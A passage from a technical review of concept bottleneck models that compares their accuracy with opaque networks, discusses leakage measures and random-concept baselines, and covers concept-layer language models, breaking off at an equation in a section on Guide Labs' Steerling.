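*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the example images with automatically generated concepts. The language model GPT-3 lists features of each class, and filters remove those that are too long or too similar to a class name. CLIP then scores how well each concept fits each training image. A linear layer on the frozen network learns one unit per concept, whose value rises and falls with CLIP's score. The last layer keeps only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class so that a person can read them. As far as Oikarinen and colleagues know, this was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in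 1,000 classes.

The next table compares strict bottlenecks with opaque models. All figures are percentages of correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Study | Task | Concepts | Network | Opaque | Bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint | Birds | 112 | trained | 82.5 | 80.1 | −2.4 |
| Koh and colleagues, sequential | Birds | 112 | trained | 82.5 | 75.7 | −6.8 |
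| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 170 | frozen | 88.8 | 77.7 | −11.1 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 170 | frozen | 70.1 | 52.0 | −18.1 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Birds | 112 | frozen | 61.2 | 58.8 | −2.4 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 128 | frozen | 88.8 | 86.4 | −2.4 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 824 | frozen | 70.1 | 65.1 | −5.0 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Birds | 211 | frozen | 76.7 | 74.3 | −2.4 |
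| Oikarinen and colleagues | Places365 | 2,202 | frozen | 48.6 | 43.7 | −4.9 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | ImageNet | 4,505 | frozen | 76.1 | 72.0 | −4.2 |

For the label-free models, the loss on ImageNet is larger than on CIFAR-10 but smaller than on CIFAR-100. A bottleneck can evidently handle a thousand classes without a collapse in accuracy, though this result is weaker because the number of concepts also grew. The frozen network for ImageNet, ResNet-50, computes 2,048 features, fewer than the 4,505 concepts. A linear layer with more outputs than inputs need not lose any information, so an unrestricted last layer could undo it and reproduce the opaque model, regardless of what the concepts were called. Only the limit on nonzero weights prevents this. The same applies to Places365. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen concepts would help show how much the names contribute.

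Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the concepts themselves don't reduce accuracy. Their evidence is a control that applies the same limit of 25 to 35 weights per class directly to the opaque network's features. It scored 83.0 percent on CIFAR-10, 58.3 on CIFAR-100 and 38.5 on Places365, well below the concept models. But on the bird dataset and ImageNet it scored 76.0 and 74.4 percent, 1.7 and 2.4 points higher than the concept models.

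The difference may come from the frozen networks. For the birds and ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues used networks that had already been trained on those classes, and whose features may separate them with few weights. For the other three tasks, they used networks trained on something else. Rearranging those networks' features into concepts could make a sparse last layer more effective, even if it adds no information. The control therefore supports the narrower claim that concepts are a good basis for sparse classification when the network's own features don't suit the task.

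The opaque baselines also differ between studies. Both frozen-network studies took a ResNet-18 for the birds from the same public collection of models, but one reports an accuracy of 61.2 percent and the other 76.7. Oikarinen and colleagues list 59.6 percent for the post-hoc bottleneck next to their own baseline of 76.7, which makes its loss look like 17 points instead of 2.4. Whatever the cause of the discrepancy, an accuracy difference is much more informative when both figures come from the same study.

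### Concepts selected to match an opaque teacher

More recent methods often start from what a network has already learned. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network's features and has a multimodal language model describe and score them. It then selects some of these concepts and rebuilds each image's features from a sparse combination of them. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) also start with unnamed concepts, and they measure the loss of accuracy on six image datasets.

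The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that represents a network's features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary (8,192 entries here). The opaque "teacher" is a small two-layer network trained on the same frozen features. The method finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, locates the parts of those images that affect the teacher's output but have little effect on the bottleneck's, and adds the dictionary entry that best accounts for the difference. It repeats this until the gap closes or stops shrinking. An automated system then names the selected concepts.

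The resulting bottleneck was 0.3 points more accurate than the teacher on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, using 34 concepts. It was also more accurate by 0.3 points on 15 kinds of machines, using 110 concepts, and by 1.1 points on 102 kinds of flowers, using 166. It was less accurate by 0.3 points on a mixture of animals and machines, 1.8 points on ten dog breeds and 2.2 points on seven kinds of skin lesions. These figures use balanced accuracy, which weights classes equally, and are averaged over three runs. Several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

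This is good evidence that a few dozen to a few hundred learned features can replace the full feature list with little loss. It is weaker evidence about concepts that people choose beforehand, because the method can pick any features that reproduce the teacher. The stopping rule also makes similar accuracy likely, so the difficulty of a task shows partly in how many concepts it needs. The skin lesions needed 447 concepts, thirteen times as many as Imagenette.

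Stammer and colleagues also tried concepts that are only present or absent, rather than graded by strength. Classifying the flowers then took 335 concepts instead of 166, and the gap on skin lesions grew from 2.2 to 4.6 points. This fits the theoretical point that yes/no values can carry less information. The dog breeds were an exception, because yes/no concepts matched the teacher there, though it took 89 of them instead of 37.

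### What makes the gap large or small

The choice of concepts seems to matter at least as much as their number. On CIFAR-10, the post-hoc bottleneck lost 11.1 points of accuracy with 170 general concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried 206 concepts related to the ten classes, taken from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and used CLIP to turn their names into directions. This reduced the loss to 5.5 points. The label-free model lost only 2.4 points with 128 concepts. All three models used the same frozen network, but the methods differed in other ways, so better concepts may not explain the whole improvement.

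Stammer and colleagues ran a cleaner test in AnyBottle, replacing their selection method with random choice from the same dictionary. With about as many concepts, the bottleneck for skin lesions ended up 11.7 points behind the teacher instead of 2.2. Adapting the dictionary to the task mattered just as much for skin lesions. The gap was 12.4 points with the original dictionary, which came from general web images. But extra concepts may add nothing once a list is long enough. Removing the limit on the length of names gave the label-free ImageNet model almost a thousand more concepts but left its accuracy at 71.9 percent.

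The accuracy gap grows when classes differ in fine details that the concept list doesn't cover. With the same 170 concepts and the same frozen network, accuracy fell by 11.1 points on ten classes and 18.1 on a hundred. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of two snake species whose patterns differ too finely to describe easily in words. In Stammer and colleagues' tests, the bottleneck was less accurate than its teacher on dog breeds, which include the very similar Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, but not on Imagenette. The loss can still be small when the concepts cover the fine details. The bird attributes describe the kinds of features that separate species, and three of the four bird results in the table show a loss of only 2.4 points.

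When the network is frozen, both models use the same features, so the accuracy gap between them reflects only the last step from features to answer. It leaves out anything the opaque model could gain from training the whole network. On Places365, for example, the label-free model trails its frozen baseline by 4.9 points. That baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reaches 48.6 percent, while the ResNet-50 used by Chen and colleagues was trained on Places365 itself and reaches 54.7 percent. Someone who could train the whole network might therefore give up about 11 points by choosing the concept model, although the figures come from different studies.

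Training the whole network could also help the bottleneck, because the features can then adapt to the concepts. This may be why the trained bottlenecks predicted bird attributes much better than probes on an opaque network did. None of these studies trained the same bottleneck on both frozen and trainable features, so the net effect of freezing is unclear.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

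Benchmark accuracy cannot show whether a model uses its concepts as intended. Debot and Marra trained two linear models to predict whether people in celebrity photographs look young, each with named concepts and a side channel of unnamed units. They penalized one model when disabling the side channel changed its predictions. Its accuracy was 84.75 percent, compared with 84.94 percent for the model without the penalty. But without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to units in the side channel, and the penalty shifted the weight towards concepts such as gray hair.

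The concept names may also be wrong. For Imagenette, AnyBottle selected a concept that its automated naming system called a fuel nozzle, but several of the images that activated it most strongly probably showed chainsaw handles. Correcting the name would not change the model's accuracy. Because the method copies the teacher, the bottleneck can also reproduce a teacher's reliance on a misleading feature and still score well.

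Such differences matter when someone edits a model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a misleading feature, for instance showing tables only with dogs, then tested them on tables without dogs. Across ten such cases, the plain bottleneck averaged 65.6 percent accuracy and the version with a residual 65.7. They then deleted the misleading concept's weight and enlarged the remaining weights to compensate. Accuracy rose to 75.0 percent for the plain bottleneck but to 71.3 for the version with a residual, probably because information about the dog could still get through the residual. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete in a similar experiment, both versions improved by 9 to 10 points, so a residual does not always make editing less effective.

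## Tests of whether the representation really matches the concepts

A concept bottleneck model can match an opaque model's accuracy because its concepts cover nearly everything the task needs, or because it also uses other information from the photograph. Distinguishing these cases requires testing what information the concept values contain and how the answer depends on them.

### Correct concepts that carry extra information

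In the example with four equally common species, species 3 and 4 have neither a hooked bill nor a red wing, so a model given only these two concepts can be at most 75 percent accurate. But most bottlenecks pass on a score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose the score for "red wing" is 0.98 for species 1, 0.05 for species 3, and 0.02 for species 2 and 4. Although these scores round to the right value for every bird, the last layer can use the difference between 0.05 and 0.02 to separate species 3 from species 4, which raises accuracy to 100 percent.

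Joint training encourages this. With the usual logarithmic losses, a score of 0.05 instead of 0.02 adds about 0.03 to the concept loss for a bird of species 3. Identifying the species confidently instead of guessing between two reduces the task loss by up to 0.69 for every bird of either species. The change therefore lowers the total loss unless the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss is very large.

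Reports of the problem began in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and others traced which pixels influenced each concept prediction. As Sinha and Zhang summarise the result, these included irrelevant ones in the background. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes how Mahinpei and others showed in the same year that a last layer can exploit what continuous scores reveal about other concepts or about the task. (Sinha and Zhang's survey has this the other way round, with yes/no values leaking more than scores, but later measurements contradict it.)

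In 2022, Havasi and others proposed passing only yes/no concept values to the last layer, with a side channel for information the concepts lack. Even with rounded values, a network that learns the concepts and the task together could still predict a red wing for every bird of species 4. Independent training prevents this because the last layer learns only from true concept values.

### Two measures of leakage

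Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the learned values $\hat C_i$ of each concept with the true values $C_i$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;r(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-r(C_i,C_j)\big),\qquad r(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

$I$ is again mutual information, $H$ is entropy (the total uncertainty in bits), and $r$ is the information two quantities share, scaled by their entropies. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is how much more information a concept's learned value contains about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is how much more information two concepts' learned values share than their true values do. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts.

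In the four-species example, the true value of "red wing" provides 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to name the species, while the learned score provides 1.5. The extra 0.69 bits, divided by 2, give a concepts-task leakage (CTL) of 0.34 for this concept. If "hooked bill" always scores 0 or 1, it leaks nothing, and the average across the two concepts is 0.17. The interconcept leakage is 0.06, because a red-wing score of 0.05 also indicates that the bill is not hooked. Real scores vary continuously, so Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points. CTL is measured one concept at a time, so it would miss information about the answer that appears only in combinations of concepts.

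A test of the two measures gave trained models the true concept values and compared their accuracy with that of a last layer trained on true values from the start. A large shortfall indicates that a model's last layer depends on something the true concepts do not contain. On synthetic images of coloured solids, bottlenecks with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ both predicted essentially every concept and class correctly. Given the true concept values, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ had no shortfall, while the one with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell 67 points short.

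They repeated the comparison on eight datasets, six of them synthetic, with at least 60 models for each. The correlation between CTL and the shortfall was 0.72 for the bird photographs, and ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for one set of coloured solids. ICL usually correlated somewhat less well. An older measure, based on training small networks to predict one concept from the value of another, did worse than CTL on all eight datasets, with correlations of 0.44 for the birds and −0.06 for the skin lesions. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in the shortfall between models, and 0.49 for only a quarter, so the scores are useful for choosing between designs but can't replace a test of interventions.

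According to Parisini and colleagues, a poor response to interventions is always a sign of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, but a good response does not rule it out.

### What makes concepts leak

Parisini and colleagues then varied the design of the models. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero, and some models no longer learned the task well when $\lambda$ was about 10 or more. Raw scores, which can be any number, leaked more than probabilities even at high $\lambda$. A last layer too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. The network can do part of the last layer's computation earlier and store the result in the concept values.

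Shortening the list of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and the skin lesion concepts from 18 to ten. To estimate how complete each list was, they trained a small network on the true concept values. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 84 percent for birds and from 99.9 to 84 percent for skin lesions. Bottlenecks with a low $\lambda$ were still about as accurate with the short lists as with the full ones, because leakage compensated for the missing concepts, but those with a high $\lambda$ lost accuracy.

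A bottleneck is therefore probably leaking if it matches an opaque model even though a flexible classifier does badly on the true concept values.

### A penalty on extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to encode its concept, but nothing prevents the unit from encoding other information too. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole photograph in the decimal places of its value.

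Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that unit $j$ holds about the input beyond its concept. For yes/no concepts this takes a simple form. Training adds random noise to every unit and penalises

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before the noise, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls all birds without a red wing towards the same value, and the noise blurs the differences that remain. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strict the bottleneck is.

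To find out what leaks, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list, then trained small networks to predict them from the model's units. The last two columns of the table show what share of the uncertainty about these properties the units remove, beyond the information the true concepts already provide. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, opaque | Accuracy, bottleneck | Accuracy, strong penalty | Withheld information, bottleneck | Withheld information, strong penalty |
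|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shape | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Birds | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AwA2, animals | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

On Shapes3D, the concepts were an object's colour and size, and the task was to identify which of four shapes it had. Colour and size reveal almost nothing about shape, but the ordinary bottleneck reached 100 percent accuracy. The strong penalty reduced this to 30 percent, not far above guessing, so leakage had accounted for nearly all of the original accuracy.

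On real photographs, whose concepts are more informative about the answer, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with the ordinary bottleneck. A truly strict bottleneck may lose more accuracy, because on CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly reduced the withheld information and most of the leak remained. On the birds, a medium penalty left accuracy at 77.4 percent, the same as the opaque model's, while the withheld information fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. That reduction is little more than the variation between runs.

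Concept accuracy, the usual check on concept quality, would not have revealed any of this. On the birds, it was 96.3 percent for the ordinary bottleneck and 95.8 percent with the strong penalty. Interventions were more revealing. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected many of the ordinary bottleneck's concepts, it sometimes made more errors, whereas stricter models gained more from the same corrections.

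### Concept embeddings

Some designs give extra information a place in the model on purpose. A concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represents each concept with two lists of numbers, or vectors. For "red wing", the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the photograph, together with a probability $p$ that the wing is red. The last part of the model receives the mixture

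$$p\,\mathbf{c}^{+}+(1-p)\,\mathbf{c}^{-}$$

The concept loss applies only to $p$. Both vectors are free to carry anything else about the bird, provided that $p$ comes out right.

These models often match the accuracy of opaque ones, even with very few concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90 percent of the bird attributes left accuracy essentially unchanged. This is useful in practice, but it is also strong evidence that the accuracy does not come from the concepts. In their own tests, task accuracy correlated with how much information the vectors contained about the answer, but not with concept accuracy. A stronger concept loss also made each vector more informative about the other concepts, the opposite of its effect in an ordinary bottleneck.

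Corrections are hard to interpret in these models. When a birder sets "red wing" to "yes", the model uses the "present" vector, which still depends on the photograph. To make corrections effective, designers set randomly chosen concepts to their true values during training. The network can then learn to put more information about the species into whichever vector matches the concept's true value. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it in the bird data and one synthetic dataset, but not in the skin lesion data or the two kinds of synthetic images. Where this leakage occurs, a correction can improve the answer because it selects the more informative vector, even if the model makes little use of the wing's colour.

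### How often a side channel changes the answer

For any model with a side channel, Debot and Marra propose a more direct test. They replace the side channel's content with a value that does not depend on the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS}=P\big(\hat Y_{\text{with side channel}}=\hat Y_{\text{without}}\big)$$

A sidechannel independence score (SIS) of 60 percent means that 40 percent of the model's answers change when the side channel carries no information. With 1,000 test examples, the bound used in the paper puts the true score within about 4 points of the measured one, with 95 percent confidence. The paper's own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow. The same test would work for the residual in a language model.

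Debot and Marra applied it to photographs of celebrities and to the task of adding two handwritten digits. They rounded the concepts to yes/no values, which minimizes leakage through the scores. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, even in the addition task, where the concepts are the digits and fully determine the sum.

They then added a penalty on the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. In the addition task, models with a flexible last stage stopped using the side channel and stayed highly accurate. Models with a linear last stage could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A linear layer cannot compute the sum from the digits, so the side channel has to supply useful combinations of them.

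On the celebrity photographs, whose concepts are incomplete, a stronger penalty made the models less dependent on the side channel but also somewhat less accurate. The loss can be small, and the linear model for judging whether people look young lost 0.2 points. Randomly switching the side channel off during training, a simpler way to encourage the use of concepts, reduced the dependence less. The penalty also made the models respond better to interventions, but Debot and Marra warn against inferring independence from a good response, since a model can rely on its concepts and its side channel at the same time.

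### Random concepts

If accuracy depended on what the concepts mean, replacing them with meaningless ones should ruin it. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that it often need not. Suppose a frozen network computes $d$ features, and $k$ "concepts" are random combinations of those features. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original features, the best linear classifier on the random concepts differs from it by an expected squared error of at most

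$$E(k)\;\le\;\begin{cases} v\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. With at least as many random concepts as features, a linear layer can recover the features exactly. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts on 2,048 features, is well past that point, and only its limit on nonzero weights makes a difference.

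*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared real concepts with random directions in bottlenecks that others had added to frozen networks. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and the real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. The accuracy of such a model is therefore almost no evidence for or against a match between its directions and the concepts they are named after. A direction called "stripes" may still detect stripes very well.

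Large concept vocabularies probably make this mismatch worse. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), bottlenecks that learned their concepts from vision-language models often predicted the answer about as well as an ordinary bottleneck, but their concepts were much less accurate. Restricting them to the dataset's own concepts made their answers less accurate. The paper's hypothesis is that a longer list of concepts preserves more information about the answer even when the entries mean nothing.

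### Accuracy with only a few concepts

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. A limit of five prevents the last layer from undoing the bottleneck. Five fixed random directions would preserve very little of the information in 2,048 features, but a model can preserve more because its five concepts are selected from thousands of candidates.

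In its own paper, VLG-CBM was more accurate than earlier methods by 4.27 to 51.09 percent on five benchmarks when limited to five effective concepts. The smallest margin fell to 0.45 percent when accuracy was averaged over several such limits. A method that looks competitive with many concepts per class can evidently do badly when it may use only as many as a person can read for each decision.

A single concept can leak information about the class even when the number of concepts is limited. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label the training images, and the detector checks only for concepts that a language model proposed for the image's true class. If "hooked bill" is on the list for hawks but not for parrots, every parrot is labelled as lacking one, so the label partly encodes the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues,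 2026) identifies this as a remaining source of leakage. It also reports that the best bottlenecks with concepts fixed in advance fall well behind opaque models once the comparison controls for leakage.

### Whether the concepts in use are true

A model may also use few concepts and choose the wrong ones. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities: the share of concepts that are inactive for an image (sparsity, $S$), the share of active concepts that are truly present (precision, $P$), and accuracy on the task ($A$). Clarity is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low:

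$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1A}$$

One study compared two models that scored 312 bird attributes, one trained on attribute labels and the other relying on CLIP's general ability to match images to words. When both used the same method for selecting concepts, they were 77.5 and 76.4 percent accurate at naming the species. The first used about 11 attributes per image, of which 54 percent were correct. The second used about 14, of which 18 percent were correct. Clarity was 0.72 for the first model and 0.38 for the second.

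The models got 90 and 87 percent of all 312 attributes right, which greatly understates the difference between them. Few attributes are present in any one photograph, so a model can score well by leaving nearly all of them inactive. Precision is a better test, although noise in the labels for single photographs probably lowers it somewhat.

In one study, 50 people saw the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had named the right class. Their average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, so precision may account for most of Clarity's correlation with trust. Accuracy alone had a slightly negative relation to trust.

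Clarity and the leakage scores measure different failures. Precision depends only on which concepts are active, so it cannot detect information hidden in the exact value of a correct score, as in the four-species example. Under the leakage scores, a concept that is merely wrong counts as badly learned, not as leaking.

### How much leakage to accept

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because most real concept lists are incomplete and few people will use a model that gives up a lot of accuracy. In an experiment with 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck named 47.6 percent of species correctly, while a hybrid model with the same attributes and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3 percent.

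Missing attributes explain only part of this gap of almost 26 points. In Parisini and colleagues' test, a small network that received the true values of 22 bird attributes reached 84 percent. If the bottleneck used the same attributes, as seems likely, much of its shortfall must come from wrong concept predictions and its linear last layer. Better concept detectors or a more flexible last layer might then recover some of the accuracy without leakage.

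What matters, on Espinosa Zarlenga's account, is where the extra information sits. Leakage is "benign" if the representation splits into a part for each concept, which interventions change, and a remainder $R$, which they leave alone. The remainder must hold what the concepts lack, so that

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

and what each concept contributes to the answer must sit in its own part. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the task loss that results when every concept has its true value. The last layer then has to make good use of correct concepts while the remainder supplies the rest. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this term outweighs everything else.

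Without the term, the hybrid with 500 extra units barely responded to interventions. Adding the term allowed corrections to raise its accuracy, and after several corrections the hybrid was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 attributes corrected. But the hybrid had started almost 26 points ahead, so this does not show that it gained more from the corrections. The two models' concepts were about equally good, with a 93.7 percent chance of ranking a random bird with an attribute above one without it for the hybrid and 93.9 percent for the bottleneck.

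Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which concepts had the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five. Two bottlenecks from different training runs shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck. Even a network with no concept loss became responsive to interventions when trained with the extra term, and its units matched the concepts moderately well.

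These results show that leakage does not necessarily make interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable as the bottleneck, because concept accuracy and interventions failed to reveal leakage in several of the earlier tests, and 500 units with small weights can together outweigh five with large weights. Debot and Marra's test would show how often those 500 units decide the answer, but Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading features, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem.

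*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that when the concepts are incomplete, leaked information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues are stricter, concluding that if the concepts are incomplete and nobody can add more, the task is not suited to a concept-based approach with the available data.

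The disagreement is partly about what people need the concepts for. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may store hints of it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase or change those hints. Benign leakage would keep the hints in separate units, so the correction would work as intended. But the doctor still could not see or correct what the model had inferred about the spread.

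## Language models trained with a concept layer at several sizes

A language model has to continue text on any subject, unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of classes. No practical list of named concepts could determine every next word, so the text-generating models described here also have a side channel that carries information outside the concepts. A small performance gap to an opaque model is therefore weaker evidence that the concept layer does little harm. Researchers have built these models with 24 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), so we can still examine whether the gap grows with scale.

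### Protein models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained such models at four sizes with 718 concepts. Software computes 14 of these, such as electric charge, from the sequence. The other 704 come from database annotations and include species, function and location in the cell.

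The model predicts the concepts from a summary of the whole sequence. For each hidden amino acid, a linear layer combines the concepts with a second, unlabeled list of numbers, called the side channel. An extra training term penalizes overlap between the two. Ismail and colleagues think leaving out the side channel would reduce performance too much, but they acknowledge that including it may let the model work without using the concepts.

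They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random from this model's whole vocabulary would give 33.

| Model | Use of concepts | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model | predicts them | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER | none (opaque) | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
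| ESM2 | none (opaque) | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Tagged model | receives them as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Tagged model with concept loss | receives and predicts them | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |

Ismail and colleagues report no significant drop in performance compared with unconstrained models. The table is consistent with that but can't establish it. Against LBSTER, the concept model is far better at 24 million parameters and 8 percent worse at 150 million, and two points that disagree this much do not show a trend. A different group trained ESM2 with its own procedure. ESM2's perplexity is 51 percent higher than the concept model's at 150 million parameters but only 20 percent higher at 3 billion, and the concept model did not improve at all between its two largest sizes. The cost of the concept layer may grow with scale, or the largest model may have needed more training, or the antibodies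 may leave little room for improvement.

The tagged models are a closer match to the concept model because they were trained on the same sequences and concepts. At 24 million parameters they do about as well as the concept model, but at 150 million their perplexity is 14 to 18 percent lower. They have an unfair advantage, though, because their input includes properties computed from the sequence, which contain some information about the hidden amino acids.

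The concept model uses its concepts. In one test, the experimenters hid 5 percent of a protein's amino acids, set one of the 14 computed properties to a high or low value, and let the model fill in the gaps. They could then calculate the property for the new sequence, a more direct check than is possible with bird photographs. The property nearly always changed in the intended direction, and on average by three times as much as with the tagged models. Larger concept models were no easier to control than small ones, even though they predicted amino acids better.

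### Text classifiers and a correction that uses the answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained language models to classify text. ChatGPT listed 208 to 476 concepts for each task, such as "overpriced" for Yelp reviews. A separate model scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the language model learned to predict these scores. A linear layer then chose the class from the predicted scores alone.

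The next table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate the models with a concept layer were than opaque versions of the same networks. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, AGnews contains news items on four subjects, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

| Network | Concept scores | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | uncorrected | −4.50 | −4.66 | −4.99 | −0.86 |
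| RoBERTa | corrected | −0.55 | +0.28 | −0.55 | +0.11 |
| GPT-2 | uncorrected | −2.85 | −4.15 | −5.00 | −0.81 |
| GPT-2 | corrected | −0.82 | −0.36 | −1.85 | +0.07 |
| Gemma2-2B | corrected | −0.16 | +2.31 | −0.67 | +0.06 |

The correction removes most of the gap, but it uses the correct class labels to do so. ChatGPT proposed each concept for a particular class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero in every training text from another class. A negative review that praises the "amazing flavors" therefore gets a zero for that concept. Sun and colleagues present this as a way to fix inaccurate scores, and it probably does fix some. But it also adds class information to the concept scores, much as the object detector's labels did for the birds in VLG-CBM, so the corrected results are weak evidence that the concepts suffice. The uncorrected gaps of 1 to 5 points are probably closer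 to the accuracy lost by using these concept lists and their imperfect scores.

Gemma2-2B is much larger than the other two networks, and the accuracy gap between its concept-layer and opaque versions is no bigger. But it has no uncorrected results, and the concept-layer version's 2.31-point lead on Yelp looks like a problem with the baseline. The opaque version got 96.3 percent of the reviews right, less than the opaque version of either smaller network, which suggests that its fine-tuning went badly.

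### Perplexity of generated text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The only concepts were the class labels of the same datasets, so a model that writes news has four (world, sports, business and technology). Unlabeled units carry all other information. To keep information about the concepts out of these units, training adds a small classifier that predicts the concept from them, and adjusts the units until the classifier can no longer do so.

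They then had each model generate text without a prompt and used the original Llama3-8B to measure the text's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Perplexity was higher for the concept model than for the opaque one in 10 of 12 comparisons. For Llama3-8B on Yelp reviews, it was 13.0 with the concept model and 6.6 with the opaque one. Sun and colleagues regard such differences as unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of around 500. The concept models' text may well be fluent, but nearly doubling the perplexity is still a large change for a constraint of two concepts.

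The concept model's perplexity, as a geometric average over the four datasets, was 16 percent higher for Mistral-7B, 37 percent higher for Llama3-8B and 67 percent higher for Llama2-13B. These figures do not establish that the increase grows with model size, because the three models come from different families and the results vary widely between datasets. The measure is also a poor proxy for quality, since dull or repetitive text is easy to predict, and it does not measure how well the models predict text written by people.

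The adversarial classifier, which keeps concept information out of the side channel, seems to make models much easier to steer while raising perplexity slightly. Removing it from Llama3-8B lowered perplexity on all four datasets, but when the experimenters strengthened a concept such as "sports", the generated text matched it only 21 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 95 percent with the classifier.

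### Steerling's three parts and four losses

All of these text models had learned language before anyone imposed concepts on them. The main evidence on training with concepts from the start comes from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026). Guide Labs sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Two of its founders, Ismail and Adebayo, also worked on the protein models.

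Just before the output, the hidden state $h$ for each token is split into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

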